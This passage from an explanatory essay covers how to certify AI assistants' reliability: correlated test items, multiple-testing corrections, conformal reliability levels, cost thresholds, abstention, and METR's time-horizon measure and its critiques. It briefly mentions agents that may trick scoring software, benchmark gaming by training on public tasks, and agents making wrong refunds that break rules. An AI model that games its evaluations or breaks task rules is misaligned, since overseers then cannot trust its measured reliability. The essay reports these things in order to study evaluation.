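*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect with school maths problems generated from templates, in which the names and numbers change but the reasoning doesn't. Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems for a small language model. When each problem came from a different template, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When ten templates supplied ten problems each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. For the ten-template tests, the usual 95% intervals were about as wide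 as before but contained the true score only 51% of the time.

The formula for repeated trials works here too, with templates in place of items and problems in place of trials. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths templates. If refund templates behaved similarly, a thousand requests from ten templates would give about as much information as 13 independent requests. Tasks from the same software project have much less in common. On SWE-bench Verified, ρ was typically about 0.03, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random.

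A test with very few sources is the hardest to correct, because it contains almost no information about how much sources differ. Qiu tried a standard correction that resamples whole projects from the results. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Intervals based on other systems' earlier results contained it 94% to 95% of the time. The shop could similarly use results from an older assistant, but for a new certificate it's simpler to draw each request from a different customer.

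### Passing by luck when there are many tasks

Certifying a system task by task gives it many chances to pass by luck. Suppose a developer tests an assistant on 100 office tasks, requires 299 trials without a failure for each, and the assistant's true reliability is just under 99% on all of them. About five tasks will pass and be wrongly certified as at least 99% reliable, though the developer can truthfully report a 95% confidence level for each certificate.

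The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of tasks. Each task then has at most a 0.05% chance of an undeserved pass, and the chance of even one among the 100 is at most 5%. This holds even if the assistant's failures on different tasks are related, which is likely when one model does them all. The 3/n approximation no longer applies, because it is only for 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends an expression for clinical trials without adverse events that works at any confidence level. For 99% reliability, the equivalent calculation here is

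n = ln(0.05/100) / ln 0.99 = 756.3

so each task needs 757 clean trials instead of 299. The whole programme grows from 29,900 trials to 75,700. The requirement rises slowly after that, and 1,000 tasks would need 986 clean trials each.

How much the correction matters depends on how many of the tasks the assistant can really do. Say its reliability is 99.9% on five of the 100 tasks and 98.9% on the rest. With 299 trials per task, about four of those five tasks pass, along with three or four of the others, so nearly half the certificates are wrong. With 757 trials per task, two or three of the five pass and almost certainly none of the others. The stricter test fails more than half of the tasks that should be certified. To certify those too, the developer would have to run a longer test that allows some failures.

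The shop needs the correction if it tests twenty versions of the assistant's instructions and certifies whichever passes, but not if it relies on a single certificate for a task it chose in advance. If all twenty versions are just below the threshold and each is tested on fresh requests, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Rankings of models have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, re-examined a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

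### A reliability level from repeated answers

Mouzouni combines repeated trials with labelled items to give each system a "reliability level" on a task. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the system the same question K times. Mouzouni's main results use ten.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing, such as "42" and "42.0", and rank the groups by how often they occurred.
3. Repeat this for n labelled items, whose acceptable answers the evaluator can recognise, and note how far down each ranking the first acceptable answer comes.
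4. Count the items where it came first and divide by n + 1.

GPT-4.1 had a reliability level of 69.9% on HumanEval, based on 82 labelled problems. Since 58/83 is 69.9%, this implies that the acceptable answer came first on 58 of the 82 problems.

The extra 1 in the denominator stands for the next, unseen item. It comes from conformal prediction, a method for attaching guarantees to predictions without assuming anything about how the system works. If all 83 items are sorted by the rank of their first acceptable answer, and the next item is like the labelled ones, it is equally likely to land in any of the 83 places. To be right 90% of the time, the evaluator must therefore include enough top-ranked answers to cover 75 of those places. The most frequent answer covers only 58, so the system would have to offer more than one answer or warn that the right one may be missing. In practice the warning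 is crude. On the three benchmarks where GPT-4.1 needed it, it appeared on 72% to 90% of the test items, including every item on which all ten answers agreed.

Mouzouni tested five models on up to five benchmarks each, in 15 combinations. The reliability levels ranged from 66.5%, for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, to 96.8%, for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The highest figure is the least trustworthy, because GPT-4.1 marked its own answers without a reference answer. The best result with an independent answer key was 96.0%, for GPT-4.1-mini on school maths.

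A reliability level estimated from a single set of labelled items is too high almost half the time, so Mouzouni adds the Clopper-Pearson lower bound. GPT-4.1 had 58 successes on 82 HumanEval problems, which gives a lower bound of 61.4%. It therefore meets a 60% requirement even by the lower bound and fails a 90% requirement by either figure. If a buyer required 65%, the level would be high enough but the lower bound would not, and the buyer should test more problems before granting a certificate.

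The level describes the most frequent of ten answers, so it applies only if the system also takes a vote in use. The refund assistant could vote on whether to pay before issuing a refund, at about ten times the running cost. As with the lenient judge, a vote doesn't correct consistent errors. If the assistant usually misreads one clause of the policy, asking it more often only makes the wrong decision look more certain. The HumanEval vote is also hard to repeat in use, because Mouzouni grouped the programs by running them against the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer without those tests couldn't tell which program belonged to the winning group.

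The guarantee requires the labelled items and future items to be *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping them would not change the probability of any pattern of results. Random draws from one population satisfy this. Mouzouni lists three things that break it: choosing the labelled items by hand, for instance to include more hard cases; updating the system after the test; and facing users who have studied the labelled items and tailor their requests accordingly. If only the mix of requests has changed, and the shop knows how it changed, it can reweight the labelled items to match. The zero-failure rule and the Clopper-Pearson bound require the same kind of match between tested and future requests, and also require independent trials.

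Exchangeability within a public benchmark doesn't guarantee reliability on the shop's own work. If a model memorised the benchmark during training, the labelled and unlabelled items are still exchangeable, so the guarantee holds for the benchmark but doesn't extend to customers' requests, which the model has never seen. Mouzouni advises labelling a few hundred items from the work the system will do.

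## How reliable must a system be before it counts as able?

The refund certificate requires 97% reliability, but the threshold could have been 90% or 99.9%. Statistics can show whether an assistant meets a threshold, but the right threshold depends on how valuable a success is and how much harm a failure does.

### The break-even success rate

Suppose the shop gains B whenever the assistant handles a request correctly and loses L whenever it doesn't. With a success rate of p, the average result per request is

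p × B − (1 − p) × L

which is positive only when

p > L / (B + L)

Suppose an employee's time on each request costs $10 and a mishandled request costs $1,000. If the assistant replaces the employee, the shop gains $10 from a success and loses $990 from a failure, since it saves the $10 either way. The assistant has to succeed more than 99% of the time for the shop to come out ahead. At 99.9%, the shop gains an average of $9 per request, and at 98% it loses an average of $10.

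This calculation assumes that employees never make mistakes. If they mishandle 2% of requests, they cost the shop an average of $30 per request instead of $10, and the assistant only has to handle more than 97% of requests correctly.

An average loss can also hide a few very expensive failures. If 99 of every 100 failures cost $10 each and the other cost $98,000, the average loss would still be about $990. A test of 300 requests at 99% reliability would produce about three failures, probably none of them the expensive kind, so the shop would conclude that failures are cheap.

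### What a reviewer changes

A person who checks each decision before the money leaves lowers the threshold. Let the check cost c and catch a share d of the failures. If a caught failure costs nothing beyond the check and the employee's usual time, the assistant pays for itself when

p > ((1 − d) × L + c) / (B + (1 − d) × L)

Guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that an industrial plant operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred. If a check costs $2, a reviewer who misses one failure in ten lowers the shop's threshold from 99% to 93%, and one who misses one in a hundred lowers it to 60%. If the check costs $10, as much as doing the work, no success rate is high enough.

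A refund reviewer may do worse than HSE's operators because they often respond to an alarm, while nothing alerts her to the one bad decision among dozens of good ones. If she misses half the failures, the threshold is still 98%. Review works better where errors are easy to see or test, and Rabanser and colleagues credit review with the wide adoption of coding assistants that are far from perfectly reliable.

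### What a chain of steps changes

If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, they all succeed with probability pⁿ, so a hundred steps at 99% each all succeed only 37% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that, at 99% per step, the chance that every step succeeds falls below one half at 69 steps. To complete the hundred-step job 99% of the time, an agent needs 99.99% reliability on each step.

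*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, by the same arithmetic, a small gain in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. An agent with per-step accuracy p can complete ln(s) / ln(p) steps before its chance of having made no mistake falls to s. For a 50% chance, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps, about ten times as many, at 99.9%.

Real steps aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate success on long tasks. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks. If errors were independent, it would have succeeded at 33.0% of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded at 22.2%. Across all ten models tested, however, the average fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the 34% that independence would give (0.763⁴). *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, therefore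 treats independent errors as a useful baseline that experiments haven't confirmed. It reports that long runs tend either to go well or to derail completely.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Part of the drop probably comes from runs that had already gone wrong, since the agents rarely recovered from an error. The drop doesn't establish that a first mistake becomes more likely as a run goes on.

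If a check repaired nine in ten mistakes before the next step, the hundred-step job would succeed 90% of the time instead of 37%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors, so the check may have to come from outside the agent, for example from software that compares each payment with the order.

### Thresholds from research, industry and aviation

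METR's research on time horizons uses success rates of 50% and 80%, but safety engineers work with much lower failure rates. An overview by IEC (2022), which publishes the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, describes four "safety integrity levels" for functions such as an emergency shutdown. *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sets a separate limit for each severity of failure.

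| Where people use it | Failures allowed | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Research on AI agents | 50% or 20% of attempts | Any unsuccessful attempt |
| Industrial safety function, lowest level | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | The function doesn't work when needed |
| Industrial safety function, highest level | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | The function doesn't work when needed |
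| Aircraft, major failure | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours | A significant loss of safety margin, or physical distress to passengers |
| Aircraft, catastrophic failure | About 1 in a billion flight hours | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft |

The industrial and aviation limits depend on the consequences of failure, much as the shop's does. In IEC's example, a hazard would kill one person about every ten years. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 makes that about every 800 years, and engineers choose the factor according to how much risk society will tolerate. METR chose its percentages for comparing models. If they were used to decide whether a system may act, a 50% threshold would suit only work in which a failure does no more harm than a success does good, and an 80% threshold only work in which the harm is at most four times the good.

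The units also differ, since the assistant's reliability is measured per request and the aviation figure per hour. An assistant that handles 60 requests an hour at 99% reliability makes a mistake roughly every hundred minutes. That is far more often than one failure in a billion hours, but the aviation figure counts only failures that kill people, and most mistaken refunds only annoy customers.

The limits also rest on different evidence. By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The FAA instead requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so manufacturers install backups and analyse how several parts could fail together. It also accepts that a complex system may be impossible to test exhaustively, and lets manufacturers rely partly on disciplined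 development, which includes identifying all of the system's requirements.

Language models fit this approach badly. They have no complete list of requirements, and a second copy of a model is a poor backup because it will tend to make the same mistakes. Faulty requirements cause many failures even in conventional machinery. IEC cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents, which traced 44% of the failures mainly to errors in the specification.

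### Reliability beyond the success rate

Safety engineers also ask how a system fails. Rabanser and colleagues compared practice in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and other fields. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve metrics for AI agents.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
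| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious its violations are |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. System B, which succeeds 80% of the time on every item, could be perfectly calibrated by always stating 80%, but its stated confidence would not indicate which attempts would fail. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination. It is one minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

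The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA items and the 26 verified tau-bench items. Each agent attempted every item five times, with temperature set to zero where the model allowed it. In further runs, the researchers made 20% of tool calls fail, changed the format of the data and reworded the instructions. They also asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing.

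Overall reliability, an average of the first three dimensions, improved much less than accuracy over those two years. It rose moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. This is partly because most models already scored close to the maximum for handling faults and changed formats. Consistency, however, had plenty of room to improve but stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

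Rewording the task did little harm to most leading models on tau-bench but caused large drops in performance for several models on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that tau-bench leaves an agent few valid ways to proceed, whereas on GAIA reading the task slightly differently can lead to a completely different web search. Calibration improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse.

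The researchers kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%. The newest models broke fewer rules on tau-bench, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

System A's score of 1 on the outcome-consistency formula is the highest possible, and system B's 0.36 is the lowest possible at an average success rate of 80%. But using only five runs per item makes systems look more consistent than they are. An evaluator who puts the observed rates into the formula will on average get 0.49 instead of 0.36 for system B, and 0.2 instead of zero for a system that succeeds half the time on every item. This bias matters little when comparing models that all had five runs, but a certificate shouldn't treat the score as exact.

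The study is also limited to two benchmarks, one of them very small, and a single agent program for each. GPT-4o judged the rule violations and could have misjudged some. Running agents at a temperature of zero may also make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that never fails would need no separate measurement of reliability. But they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic work, and that two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. This argument is convincing at 80% accuracy, where consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 99% accuracy, consistency can't be below 0.96, so measuring it adds little. The shop would still want to know whether the failures in the remaining 1% were harmless mistakes or large payments to fraudsters, and whether it could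 predict them.

### Declining the doubtful cases

An assistant whose reliability across all requests falls below the threshold may still meet it on the requests it accepts, if it passes the doubtful ones to an employee. Statisticians call this a reject option, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to work by Chow in 1970. Researchers describe the result by its coverage and risk. For question answering, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions the system answers and risk as how often those answers are wrong.

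Suppose the shop tests its assistant on 1,000 requests and sorts them by the assistant's confidence. With invented results and the earlier costs, the trade looks like this:

| Requests accepted | Mishandled | Success rate on accepted requests | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 40 | 96.0% | −$30,000 |
| The most confident 900 | 13 | 98.6% | −$4,000 |
| The most confident 700 | 3 | 99.6% | +$4,000 |

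The assistant is too unreliable to handle everything but profitable on 70% of the work. The certificate would have to state that coverage, since a system could meet almost any threshold by declining nearly every request. The test would also have to be slightly larger, because by the exact bound, three failures in 700 accepted requests support only 98.9% reliability. Certifying 99% with three failures takes 773.

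The shop also mustn't pick the cut-off that looks best on a test and then report the success rate from that same test as if it had chosen the cut-off in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a safer procedure. The evaluator calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each cut-off, then chooses the cut-off that accepts the most cases while keeping that bound below the target.

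How much coverage remains depends on the confidence signal. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two signals for a small Qwen model on school science questions. The first was the average probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, and the second came from asking the model to check the answer. With errors limited to 10%, the first signal let the model answer 0.9% of the questions and the second 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, the self-check was only modestly better than the first signal, and a third signal did better than both, so the shop would have to test any signal on its own requests.

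Declining can also create unnecessary review work. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), one method referred about 100 questions per model for review, but the same models had answered 69% of those correctly when they simply reasoned step by step, so those referrals were unnecessary in hindsight. At the shop's costs, referring all of them would still be worthwhile, because a 69% chance of success is far below the 99% needed for answering to pay off.

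### Do models know when they will fail?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 programming problems before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve.

The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts, each of which paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one, so a model needed a 50% success rate to break even. They chose the problems so that a model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which problems it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and began accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits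 rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. All the models overestimated their chances of success, but their choices were fairly rational given those estimates.

These models are now old, but newer work also finds overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent estimated its success rate at 77% after finishing its tasks, but the actual rate was 22%.

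A model may give sensible confidence estimates but not act on them when the stakes change. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer and found that several leading models almost never declined to answer, even when the penalty was so extreme that they should have declined often. Confidence does have some influence, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that four models' stated confidence helped predict when they would decline. The shop would therefore be unwise to write "a mistake costs $1,000" in the assistant's instructions and leave the decision to the model. It can instead record the assistant's confidence and have ordinary software apply the cut-off.

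Several studies suggest that agents can recognise difficult tasks more easily than bad attempts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents by rewarding confidence that matched their results. The agents became better at predicting which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that signs of uncertainty partway through a long run were of limited use in predicting failure.

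A failure predictor can look impressive by tracking only task difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor that used only facts available before the agent started work on SWE-bench Verified. Given one successful run and one failed run, it rated the successful run as more likely to succeed 84% of the time, about as well as some systems that monitor the agent as it works.

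A warning based on difficulty would be enough for system A but useless for system B, for which every item is equally difficult.

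## Can results on tested tasks predict success on untested ones?

If an agent fails mostly on difficult items, someone who knows how difficult a new item is should be able to estimate the agent's chance of success without testing the agent on it. The shop could then test its assistant on refunds and learn something about how it would handle exchanges and warranty claims. Prunty and colleagues compare this to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete clears 85% of her attempts is little use to a coach who doesn't know how high the bars were. If he knows she can clear two metres, he can predict how she will do at other heights.

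### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Exam designers do this with a family of methods called item response theory. It gives every candidate an ability and every item a difficulty on the same scale, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a candidate with ability a attempts an item of difficulty d, and

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

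Suppose the refund assistant has an ability of 3. Its chance of success is 88% on a request of difficulty 1, 50% on one of difficulty 3 and 12% on one of difficulty 5. Its ability must be 3.5 points above a request's difficulty for a 97% chance of success, and 4.6 points above for a 99% chance.

The evaluator estimates these abilities and difficulties, which cannot be observed directly, by running many systems on many items. Software then searches for the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable. An item that only strong systems pass gets a high difficulty. The evaluator can then test a new system on only some of the items and predict its results on the rest.

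A common extension multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a slope. With a slope of 5, a system has a 99.3% chance of success on items one point below its ability and a 0.7% chance on items one point above, so it can more or less do the first kind and not the second. With a slope of 0.5, those chances are 62% and 38%. In this framework, all-or-nothing competence is the extreme case of graded competence, and a steeper slope brings a system closer to it.

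This method works only for items that other systems have already attempted. For a new item, the evaluator needs a clue to its difficulty before any system has attempted it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call the use of such a clue "capability anchoring". The best-known clue is how long the item takes a human expert. Another is a rating of its mental demands.

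### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in experts' working time, at which an agent should succeed at a given rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The two hours refer to the expert's working time, not to how long the agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

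METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. People typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people finish in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

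The agent then attempts every task in several separate runs. Software marks each run as a pass or a fail, and human reviewers check runs in which the agent may have tricked the scoring software. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the agent's predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

This is item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match each agent's results. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is

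h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In January 2026, METR expanded its collection of tasks from 170 to 228. METR uses "task" to mean a single problem, such as one refund request. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

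The horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, with faster growth in the later years. For models released since 2023, METR's new task collection gives a doubling time of 131 days, while the old one gave 165. Most of the models were the same in both estimates, so the estimated pace depends noticeably on which tasks METR includes.

By spring 2026 the collection was nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that experts expect to take people far longer than any in the original collection.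 It gives the doubling time on METR's earlier chart as four months and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, although models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement.

### One model's curve

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours for 50% success and 63 minutes for 80%. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so these two figures determine it. The ratio of 63 minutes to 14.5 hours is 0.072, which requires a β of about 0.53, and the formula then gives the horizon for any other success rate.

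| Success rate | Human time of the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours |
| 80% | 63 minutes |
| 90% | 14 minutes |
| 95% | 3 minutes |
| 97% | 72 seconds |
| 99% | 9 seconds |

If refund requests took an employee five minutes each, and the model did as well on them as on METR's software tasks of that length, it would succeed 94% of the time. That is below the 97% required for the shop's certificate, even though five minutes is less than a hundredth of the model's 50% horizon.

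The last rows of the table follow from a formula, and METR doesn't publish them. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. That is almost the same as the 299 clean trials a 99% certificate requires, and more than METR's whole collection contains. The scoring would also have to be wrong on far fewer than 1% of tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

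The shape of the curve also makes high-reliability figures unstable. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail at them. A few such failures can make the fitted curve less steep, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made the horizons of strong models too long, which lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. METR then tested the influence of short tasks by counting all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours. With those figures, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes instead of a few seconds.

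METR also found that it predicted results on unseen groups of tasks best when it gave every model the same slope. There seems to be too little data to measure how steeply each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, which a certifier would need to know to estimate a 99% horizon from a 50% one.

### Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the agent always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the rest, or that it has an even chance on each one. METR examined this for GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same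 outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if outcomes depended only on task length and chance.

So the curve slopes gently largely because some tasks of the same length are easy for a system and others are too hard. The individual results look more like those of system A, which always succeeds or always fails on a given task, than those of system B. A buyer would want to know which two-hour tasks make up the third that the system can complete, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

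Human time is still a good clue to how hard a task is for AI when tasks range from seconds to many hours. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from AI systems' results alone. The estimates had a roughly straight-line relationship with the logarithm of human time, which accounted for about four fifths of their variation (R² = 0.81). Each extra point of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. *BRIDGE* then used this relationship to estimate, from difficulty, how long people would need for tasks on other benchmarks that nobody had timed.

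A straight line relating human time to difficulty can fit well overall and still be wrong in the middle. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the systems' results and fitted a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty. The curve rises almost steadily except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A system therefore has to improve much less to move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

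The reanalysis suggests that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI systems. METR's curve for Opus 4.6, however, implies a success rate of 96% on two-minute tasks and 86% on thirty-minute ones. If the reanalysis is right, at least one of those predictions is wrong. This matters for ordinary office work, since much of it is tasks that take a few minutes.

To check their curve, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out about a fifth of the 79 groups of related tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. Their predictions were better than those from a straight line on all twelve measures. Much of the improvement came from weaker systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these systems, the new horizons fell outside METR's original margins of error.

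They don't dispute the exponential trend, and they found that the rescaled abilities in their model were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how able the systems are, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. That is reassuring for someone comparing models, but a certifier looking up a ten-minute task needs the labels to be right.

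### Too long or too short?

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the harder ones lower the average success rate more than the easier ones raise it. The arithmetic is sound. Suppose a system has an 80% chance on a typical one-hour task, but half of such tasks are two log-odds points harder and half are two points easier. Its chances are then 35% on the harder tasks and 97% on the easier ones, for an average success rate of 66%.

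However, METR fits its curve to hard and easy tasks together, so its figures should already include at least part of this effect. In METR's March analysis, reasonable alternative curves shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% but lengthened their 80% horizons by up to 100%. For Opus 4.6, a tenfold cut would reduce the 80% horizon to about six minutes, while a doubling would raise it to about two hours.

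Another complaint is that METR holds models to the wrong standard. People also fail at long tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for the longest tasks at which a model is still more reliable than the people METR hired. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. A shop deciding whether to replace a worker with a system can sensibly compare the two. But METR reports that the people it timed often failed for irrelevant reasons, so their success rate probably understates an employee's.

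### How much the horizon depends on the analysis

A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. *how to game the metr plot* points out that the leading models' horizons in 2025 lay between one and four hours, a range where METR had only 14 tasks. Because the topics of those tasks were public, a developer could have trained for them, perhaps without meaning to. When METR later left out its publicly available tasks, about 15% of the collection, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Opus 4.6 had done exceptionally well on a few public machine-learning problems, including one that it passed every time and that its predecessor had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

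The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Some of the tasks with the longest recorded times therefore probably only seem long because somebody was slow or guessed high. Correcting for this might reduce the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

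Correcting for failed attempts would raise the figures again. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that, but METR uses only the times from successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, writing on the forum LessWrong, included the failed attempts and found that models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the margins of error by 14%. A consistent error in those times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would have moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

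None of these variations changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would also be twice as long, and the rate of growth would stay the same. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and could bias the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

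METR's general reply to its critics is similar. In METR's January 2026 note, a main author of the original paper agrees that people often read too much precision into the horizons, whose error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, but stands by the long-run trend and its extrapolation, which mattered most. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally either in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to the January note, a horizon of a given length also does not make it safe to delegate all shorter tasks, since some are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

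The reply is a convincing defence of the trend. But a certificate is about the level one system has reached, and that figure changes when an analyst makes a different reasonable choice.

### A horizon belongs to a kind of work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied its method to other domains, horizons were fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. A model with a four-hour software horizon would then have a horizon of between two and six minutes for operating a computer by sight. A refund assistant that calls the shop's database through software could therefore be much more capable than the same model clicking through the shop's website.

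The feature used to predict success on new tasks is sometimes a poor predictor. According to METR, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success at freelance programming jobs and the price of the job. METR had expected price to be a decent substitute for working time and could not explain the result. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a well-known series of programming puzzles. Another formula, in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take, ranked the models similarly. The paper concludes that a horizon summarises results on one benchmark rather than being a fixed property of the model.

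Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have a clear scope, need little background knowledge and can be marked by software, whereas real work often has none of these features. METR scores its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they average 3.2 and never score above 8. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons measured inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's data.

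### Rating what each item demands

A single measure such as human time can't show why an item is hard. One refund request may take ten minutes because the customer's story is confusing, and another because the worker has to trace the order through three databases. A system could be good at one and bad at the other.

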